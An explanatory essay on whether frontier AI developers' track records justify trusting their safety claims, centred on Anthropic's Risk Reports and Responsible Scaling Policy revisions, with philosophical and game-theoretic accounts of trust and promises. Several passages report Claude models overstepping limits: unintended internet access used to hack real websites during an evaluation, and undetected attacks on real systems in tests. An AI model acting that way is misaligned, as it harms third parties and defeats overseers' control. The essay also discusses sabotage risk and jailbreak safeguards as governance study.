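# Track records and trust in AI developers' safety claims

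## What it means to trust a developer on safety

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They also produce most of the public evidence about how dangerous those models are. Each developer tests its own models, writes its own policy on severe risks and decides when a model is ready for use. Everyone else learns what the developer chooses to publish, plus the little that the law makes it disclose. Much of the argument about governing AI is therefore about the companies themselves, including when a developer's track record (what it has observably done about safety and how it has disclosed its failures) justifies relying on its judgment about the next model.

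People often mean different things by trusting a developer on safety. Some think a developer with a good record should be free to use its judgment, because rules written for this year's models will fit next year's badly. Others put more weight on public promises, which they expect to hold as long as breaking them would harm the developer. More sceptical people think no record can replace checks by outsiders.

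### A rating of "very low"

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of its periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own systems. Anthropic rated the risk from runaway automation of research and development "very low". It rated two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that uses it heavily, and known chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test.

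An outsider who accepts that conclusion has to believe, first, that the tests would have detected any dangerous capability. That became harder to believe during the year. In August 2026 Anthropic published a second report, and Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), highlighted Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before in its assessment of its newest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

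The outsider also has to accept the developer's interpretation of the results, since no formula turns test scores into a rating of "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw some non-public material when it examined the February case on automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, though the risk could still be very low. The August report also shows how much a rating depends on judgment. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its makers would reject, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded in the same document that its arguments probably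 still supported "very low". The company changed the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

The February report also listed real-time filters that block help with biological weapons, and readers had to assume that Anthropic had them switched on. According to The Next Web, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude to give Anthropic feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It still corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", and it said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. An outsider could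 not have found this gap by reading the February report carefully, because Anthropic had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

The last step is the decision to go ahead. Anthropic based its cost-benefit judgment partly on the good it could do by staying in business at the frontier. That may be right, but it means Anthropic was weighing the public's risk against benefits that included its own survival.

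### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gave the classic account of how trusting someone differs from merely relying on them. She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to keep shopping there, and they can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust him only if they also count on him not wanting them harmed. Trust, on her first approximation, is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him, and would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had slept in.

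Baier adds that A trusts B with some valued thing C, and that B normally gets some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because nobody entrusted him with the décor. In her later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier ties this discretion to a belief in the trusted person's goodwill and competence.

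Both points apply to AI. A government might sensibly trust a developer to report its test results truthfully without trusting it to decide how much risk the country should bear. And a developer that asks people to rely on its record instead of rules is asking for discretion. Outsiders then depend on what the developer will do in cases nobody specified in advance, whereas under a clear rule they need only expect it to comply.

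A babysitter can have goodwill, but it is less clear that a company can. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin gives an account of trust that doesn't require goodwill. He treats trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you on some matter when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our dealings to continue. Baier would say we merely rely on her profit-minded shopkeeper, but on Hardin's view he can count as trusted if he wants to keep our business.

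OpenAI has made this kind of argument. In June 2024, current and former staff of several developers warned in an open letter that the companies could not all be counted on to share risk information voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its "track record" and that safe systems were critical to its business model. The spokesperson added that 92% of the Fortune 500 used its tools, which they would not do if the models were unsafe. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it covers only paying customers' interest in avoiding harms they would notice. If one customer used a model to help make a weapon, most of the victims would not be customers and could not respond by cancelling a subscription.

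In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a general call for more trust makes little sense, since trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. People should want to place their trust well, which requires evidence they can assess. Elsewhere, she has described trustworthiness as competence, honesty and reliability. Under commercial pressure, a company's reliability over time depends largely on its motives, so a developer is trustworthy on a given matter if it is competent, honest and motivated enough to deserve to be relied on.

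A developer's record can support one kind of trust and leave others open, or even count against them. Anthropic's August disclosures are some evidence of its honesty but count against its competence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) came away with a moderately better opinion of the company because it had revealed alarming things it did not have to reveal, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. He also noted a further lapse. During one evaluation, Claude models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. A developer with no known failures might be better at safety than Anthropic, or might not have looked for failures.

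Motive is even harder to infer from conduct. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new regulation in September 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere and added that the measures would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Both can be true, and as long as safety and profit favor the same act, an observer cannot tell from that act which one the developer would choose if they conflicted.

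### What makes a promise bind

Someone who doubts a developer's motives may still be able to rely on its promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explains that a promise changes what other people expect when the promiser has changed its own situation so that breaking the promise would hurt it or be impossible. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable. Schelling also considers the legal capacity to be sued an asset, because people will act on the promises of a firm they can take to court.

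The reasoning fits in one line. Let *g* be what a developer gains by breaking its word, *c* what it loses if others find out, and *p* the probability that they do. A developer that cares only about its own advantage keeps the promise when

*p × c > g*.

The formula is attractive because it does not depend on goodwill, but each of its terms can change. The gain *g* grows when a rival is about to release a stronger model, so a developer may break a promise it made when competition was weaker. *p* can be very small when the promise concerns a company's internal systems. If Anthropic itself took eleven months to find that its filters were off, outsiders had little chance of finding out first.

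Developers sometimes include an escape clause in their commitments that lets them lower their safeguards if competitors do not match them. In Schelling's terms, the clause removes the penalty for backing out in exactly the situation where *g* is largest. There is still a serious case for the clause, because a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. How much the clause weakens the promise depends on who decides that the condition has been met. If the developer decides, based on evidence that only it can see, outsiders must again rely on its judgment.

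Undertakings can be ranked by how firmly they bind, which is mostly a matter of who can let the developer off.

| Undertaking | Who can change it | What a breach costs the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The developer, at any time | Little, since a changed plan is not a broken word | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals and plans |
| Revisable policy | The developer, by issuing a new version | Embarrassment, if it violates the version in force | Developers' safety frameworks |
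| Public promise | The developer, but only by visibly going back on it | Reputation | The White House and Seoul commitments |
| Contract | Both parties together | Damages and lost business | Security terms agreed with a customer |
| Law with penalties | The legislature | Fines or court orders | California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |

The order is rough. A law that nobody enforces may constrain a company less than a promise on which it has staked its reputation, and a contract protects only its parties. In practice, most confusion arises because readers tend to mistake a revisable policy for a public promise.

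### Frameworks and voluntary commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out what the developer will test for and which safeguards it will apply if a model crosses a given capability threshold. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic dates the first version of its framework to September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened its earlier pause commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, provides for a roadmap, Risk Reports, external review and internal governance, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Only the developer signs its framework, and the framework itself carries no penalty for breaking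 it.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and The Next Web reported that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. The new wording may be better. Still, thezvi writes that he takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects any frontier developer to adjust a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even if the threshold misses it.

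Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. These included internal and external security testing before release, sharing information about risks with governments and researchers, and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024) describes the commitments as voluntary and unenforceable. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at UC Berkeley, told the magazine that the companies were in effect writing the exam by which others would grade them. Outside researchers have since tried to score the companies' compliance.

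Sixteen companies, including firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess risks across a model's whole life cycle, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and be open with the public about the process. Computer Weekly reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Taken at face value, that is a pause commitment from most of the industry, though each company would set its own thresholds, judge for itself what counted as sufficient and face no penalty for breaking its promise. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

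### Who relies on the claims

Legislators and regulators need an accurate picture of the risk to decide whether to act, but they often have only the developer's account. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during tests, Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to the company that, "by your account", the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. As the phrase suggests, the congressman was relying on the company for this information. If such an account is wrong, officials lose time in which they could have intervened.

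Customers build models into their own products and systems, so a false claim about safeguards can leave them with faulty products or exposed data. They can switch suppliers and sometimes sue. Investors can sell their shares, but they still have a lot of money at stake if the claims are false. Olson wrote in September 2026 that observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion in a share offering that valued it at $2 trillion, and that markets had dipped when four leading developers endorsed a possible pause. A safety failure that forced a real halt would presumably make those shares fall much further.

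Employees know more than any of these groups but are less free to act on what they know. They rely on the company's assurances when they commit their work and reputations to it, and some would not have joined without those assurances. The signatories of the June 2024 letter wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

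The public has the most to lose and the fewest ways to respond. A person who has never used a chatbot is as exposed to an engineered pathogen as anyone else, but has no contract with the developer, holds no shares in it and did not agree to the risk. A law with penalties is the only undertaking in the table that someone could enforce on that person's behalf.

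## The case for relying on a developer's judgment

Anyone who argues for leaving developers room for judgment must explain why people with much to lose and little say should accept it. Holden Karnofsky has tried at length. In 2023 he worked with METR on the original idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time to work on its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He then led the rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 as version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) he defends his own work at his own employer, though he writes that the views are his alone, and he concedes a good deal to his critics.

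### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required a stricter level for a model that passed a capability threshold. The policy spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were late.

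Version 3.0 no longer contains this pause commitment. Many people had thought the commitment was firm, and some accuse Anthropic of breaking it, but it had always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026) of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

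Anthropic also separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. This is how the two compare in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision:

| If AI systems can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
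| stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| carry out sabotage from a position of trust | Describe the models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe |
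| automate the work of top research teams | Pursue set goals on security, monitoring, alignment and testing, and report on them with external review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the models |

RAND, a US research institute, ranks security by the attackers it can keep out. Level 4 should stop a state from stealing a model's weights. The old policy made level 4 a future requirement for Anthropic itself.

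Some procedural commitments also apply regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic keeps a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of the policy, gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, and has a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. It has also kept a narrow form of the pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model that can automate top-level research, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Karnofsky thinks clauses like this mainly signal intentions, because a developer seldom knows enough about its rivals to tell whether they apply.

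In place of the broader pause, Anthropic now has to publish two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall risk from its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that explanation relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public but can change the goals.

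### Why Karnofsky wanted looser rules

Karnofsky first argues that good rules are hard to write years ahead. In 2023 he and METR expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk, mainly from chemical and biological weapons, was low. More than nine months later, he writes, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, while laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are out before the studies finish. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that requires drastic action at that threshold will often require it at the wrong time.

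Complying with a badly chosen rule also often takes up the time of people who would otherwise be working on the most urgent safety problems. If they find a requirement unreasonable, they may satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and their colleagues may come to resent safety work in general. Karnofsky therefore wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He accepts that people who distrust the companies can reasonably want rigid commitments, since vague ones leave more room for motivated reasoning. But rigid commitments help only if their drafters predicted the future well, and otherwise make it harder to do the right thing.

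Karnofsky's next point complicates Schelling's account of promises, in which a promise is believable because breaking it would hurt the person who made it. A developer that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold can avoid the penalty by finding that it hasn't. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require it to protect its models from state-backed attackers at the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track.

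He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. The admission is unflattering to the company, but it also helps his case for removing the penalty, so it is not quite testimony against interest. The admission fits the public record. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It published the sabotage risk report it had promised for models of that strength anyway. Outsiders still cannot know whether the pressure affected the finding.

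The old policy might have been worth these drawbacks if a pause by Anthropic would have made the world much safer. Karnofsky doubts that it would. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A pause might still help by alarming governments, but he expects that while the evidence stays ambiguous, Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that in a race, an offer to call a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has a private document about them, but he has little confidence that he could turn them into a sound commitment.

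This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it depends on how rivals and governments would react to something no leading developer had tried. Circumstances also changed, and by September 2026, according to Olson, four leading developers had endorsed a possible pause. Karnofsky could fairly say that this change shows why nobody should fix such decisions in advance, but it also suggests that a company's confident predictions about its rivals can be out of date within seven months.

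Finally, he argues that a developer can drop the threat of a pause and still get difficult work done. He says goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better over five kilometres by chasing a personal record than the world record. He thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal. Missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. Staff have debated whether the Roadmap will be as powerful without the threat of a pause, and he calls this an open question.

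### The evidence from ASL-3

ASL-3 had a deployment standard, meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, and a security standard, meant to make the model's weights harder to steal. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic built classifiers for its real-time filters. These classifiers are separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also planned controls on who could get exemptions, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

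Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. In his plausible account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required robustness. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same protections. Each team had other priorities, and a failure by any of them could have undone the others' work. A public goal gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to press all of them.

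Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards. Karnofsky writes that when someone later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks this discouraged risky changes without ruling out sensible ones.

This is decent evidence that a written policy can change what a company does, although it relies on one insider's view of what would otherwise have happened. It is less clear how much the work improved safety, and Karnofsky is unsure that it deserved so much of the company's energy. A critical commenter on his post estimated that jailbreaking practically any model would take about ten hours' work, which is very little compared with the time a weapons project takes. The commenter had spent only around five hours on the question and allowed that there might be progress behind the scenes. The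 gap on the contractor platforms is a firmer reason for caution. It opened in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and the company still had not noticed it when Karnofsky praised the coordination behind the safeguards.

The success also happened under the old policy, which complicates Karnofsky's conclusion. That policy required the ASL-3 safeguards, and in principle Anthropic would have had to hold back its models without them. Karnofsky credits the public goal and thinks the threat of a pause mattered less. He may be right, but both were present in 2025, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

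The results on security were mixed, by Karnofsky's own account. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to expand its security capacity, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, and he worries that this took effort away from duller improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard, on the grounds that dangerous users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. The change may well have been sensible, but it weakened the requirement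 in the month that Anthropic had to meet it, and people outside the company had to take its word for whether the risk assessment or the deadline mattered more.

Work towards ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had driven work on ASL-3. As Karnofsky describes it, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He infers that the old policy worked only when its target was achievable, and otherwise did harm. A sceptic could accept all these facts and conclude instead that Anthropic was approaching capabilities it did not know how to make safe, and changed the rule that would have stopped it.

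### What the argument needs from a record

Karnofsky writes that flexible policies work mostly through people inside a company who take them seriously, and that a company which made a pause commitment only to look good would drop it once it mattered. He does not claim that such policies would improve a company that doesn't care about safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz concludes that "the central principle is trust" and advises readers to treat version 3.0 as a plan of action. The argument therefore applies to a developer only if the developer's record gives people reason to trust its motives, judgment and candour.

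On motives, Karnofsky offers little beyond his own assurance that many people at Anthropic are making a genuine effort. Dario Amodei points to the company's conduct, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "our track record validates the overall strategy" and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also announced two new restraints. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 30 November).

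Amodei presented both as voluntary steps, the kind of conduct a supporter of discretion would hope to see. But he recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. As in version 3.0, Anthropic does less than it thinks everyone should do, and Anthropic again decides how large the gap is.

Karnofsky's own argument contains some evidence against Anthropic's judgment. If the 2023 rules were bad, Anthropic adopted bad rules and kept them for more than two years. The commenter on his post recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic staff that they could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and would change the standard before they had to meet it. By the commenter's account, staff dismissed the warning, and some cited the company's own security experts. Karnofsky writes that he too had thought such security out of reach if powerful AI came soon, but had assumed that companies would object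 to requirements they couldn't meet. A developer that corrects a mistake usually deserves more trust than one that defends it. Still, Anthropic's earlier view of what is achievable was badly wrong, which is a reason for outsiders to be careful about relying on its present one.

Candour matters more under version 3.0 because the Risk Reports now serve much of the pause's purpose. Karnofsky argues that the change will make Anthropic more honest, since a finding of high risk no longer forces a shutdown. That's a reasonable prediction, and the higher rating for misalignment risk in August supports it. But that rating was only "low". The prediction would face a much harder test if Anthropic had to tell customers and shareholders that the risk was high and that it was going ahead anyway.

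Karnofsky does not ask governments to defer to this judgment. He is unsure whether regulators will react to version 3.0 by dismissing the companies' recommendations as empty talk or by concluding that "we can't leave this up to the companies", which he says is true. He thinks neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. If there were political will for strong regulation, he would favour something like the American system for approving medicines, in which developers choose how to show that their product is safe and someone else decides whether they have succeeded. Anthropic also writes in its policy that third parties should probably judge developers' safety arguments. Karnofsky defends giving a well-meaning company discretion over its own safety work while no adequate law exists. His argument doesn't support the much stronger claim that a developer's good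 record is a reason not to have such a law.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first. They thought the pause commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a developer's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They did not expect the same alarm if a developer admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justified deployment.

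They changed their minds after considering Anthropic's options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause later, but then it would have a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in return. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company won't follow in practice.

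They also came to value what Anthropic offered in return. The Risk Reports explain the company's decisions to proceed and cover models it uses only internally, which can be dangerous before customers use them. No other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way when they wrote. The Roadmap gave outsiders specific goals to check, whereas the old policy had referred to an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic never clearly defined. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

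Their approval is weaker support for relying on Anthropic than it may seem. The loss of the pause commitment troubled them less than it troubled others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anthropic also chose a weaker version of their third option than it could have. They suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. These measures would have demanded fairly little of Anthropic and left less to its discretion. They add that if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

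Williams and Freund's main objection is that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version of a report. Its policy requires an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and is considered significantly redacted by Anthropic's officers, board or Trust. Karnofsky replies that few suitable reviewers exist, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviewing. He expects the review requirement, though still distant, to push Anthropic to gain experience with external review now. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could do more to help suitable reviewers get established.

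### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has published the documents it promised, starting with the first Risk Report and Roadmap, which came out with version 3.0. The second report followed on 14 August, within the six-month limit, and ran to 186 pages according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic also gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of that report misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a note about Claude's conflict of interest. A check like this might catch an honest omission, but it does little to solve the problem of self-reporting.

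Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals. By 2 April it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than completing one, though, and Anthropic replaced the moonshot goal with more detailed ones. A better test was its goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding when it set this goal in February. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. This is roughly what Karnofsky predicted an achievable goal would do, although Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result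 itself.

The policy has changed four times since February. Version 3.1, on 2 April, made clear that Anthropic was still free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers, a modest move away from self-assessment. Version 3.3, in May, brought the new wording on novel weapons. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report. It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see a fully unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

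The threshold for automated research has given Anthropic the most trouble. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace level. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which strongly supports Karnofsky's first point. Yet the threshold Anthropic has been redefining is also the one that would restrict it most. It determines when Anthropic may need an external review even if the Trust does not ask for one, and when Anthropic must delay if it is in the lead.

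That event may no longer be far off. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The July definition requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so METR's figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it. Anthropic announced the same month that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

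## The case for promises backed by reputation

Karnofsky's argument works only if outsiders think well of Anthropic's motives and judgment. People who doubt both may still expect a developer to keep its promises if breaking them would damage its reputation enough. They don't much mind that the developer can revise a promise, as long as it would regret doing so.

The first safety frameworks relied on reputation. Karnofsky recalls that in 2023 he and METR needed the commitments only to be embarrassing to miss, not ironclad. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks this approach had been working, though he is scathing about how Anthropic later treated its commitments. He reads Anthropic's own history as showing that softly binding commitments, together with a record of treating breaches as a serious matter, were "very good for safety outcomes and policy adoption".

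### When a promise enforces itself

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) studies agreements that no court or regulator enforces. He argues that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies similar reasoning to a firm that promises high quality to customers who cannot check the goods before they buy. It assumes that the firm's managers want only to make money and place no value on honesty itself. The firm can cheat once, by selling poor goods at the high price, but then every customer hears about it and stops buying.

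The threat of losing customers may not be enough to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, the firm earns nothing extra from loyal customers. It therefore loses nothing when they leave, so it cheats. It keeps its word only if customers pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The premium gives the firm a continuing profit to protect.

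For a developer, a simplified version of the condition is that it keeps a promise if

*G ≤ p × δV / (1 − δ)*

Here *G* is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, *p* is the probability that others find out, and *V* is what the developer gains in each period from being believed. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to the next period compared with this one. The fraction is the total value of being believed in all future periods, counting *δV* for the next, *δ²V* for the one after, and so on. It replaces the fixed loss *c* in the simpler formula based on Schelling.

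Suppose *V* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9. The fraction is then 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If others always discover a breach, the developer will resist any temptation worth up to nine periods of being believed. If they discover only three in ten breaches, the limit falls to 2.7 periods.

Developers benefit when people believe their promises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the Responsible Scaling Policy to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, the Anthropic employee Drake Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation because he thought the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into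 law.

The formula also assumes that everyone stops dealing with the developer after a breach. If the developer loses only a third of its future benefits, the limit drops from 9 to 3. This matters for AI because the people who care most about a safety promise provide little of a developer's revenue. Version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the general pause commitment, drew hostile headlines and angry essays in February 2026, but seven months later observers still expected a share offering that would value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

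### Why cheap promises prove little

A developer that is honest on principle and one that simply follows the formula, with a limit of 2.7, will both keep every promise they could gain 1 or 2 by breaking, so their records will look the same. When breaking a promise would gain them 4, the honest developer keeps it and the other breaks it, although its character has not changed. A developer gives up little by publishing a report on schedule but a great deal by holding back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one. Years of punctual reports are therefore weak evidence of whether it would hold back the model.

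Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, says in a comment quoted by thezvi that, as far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do an expensive safe thing later have reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he gives is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with a promised ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the bargain. This is one critic's recollection and not a count, but it matches what the formula predicts for developers that care only about their own advantage.

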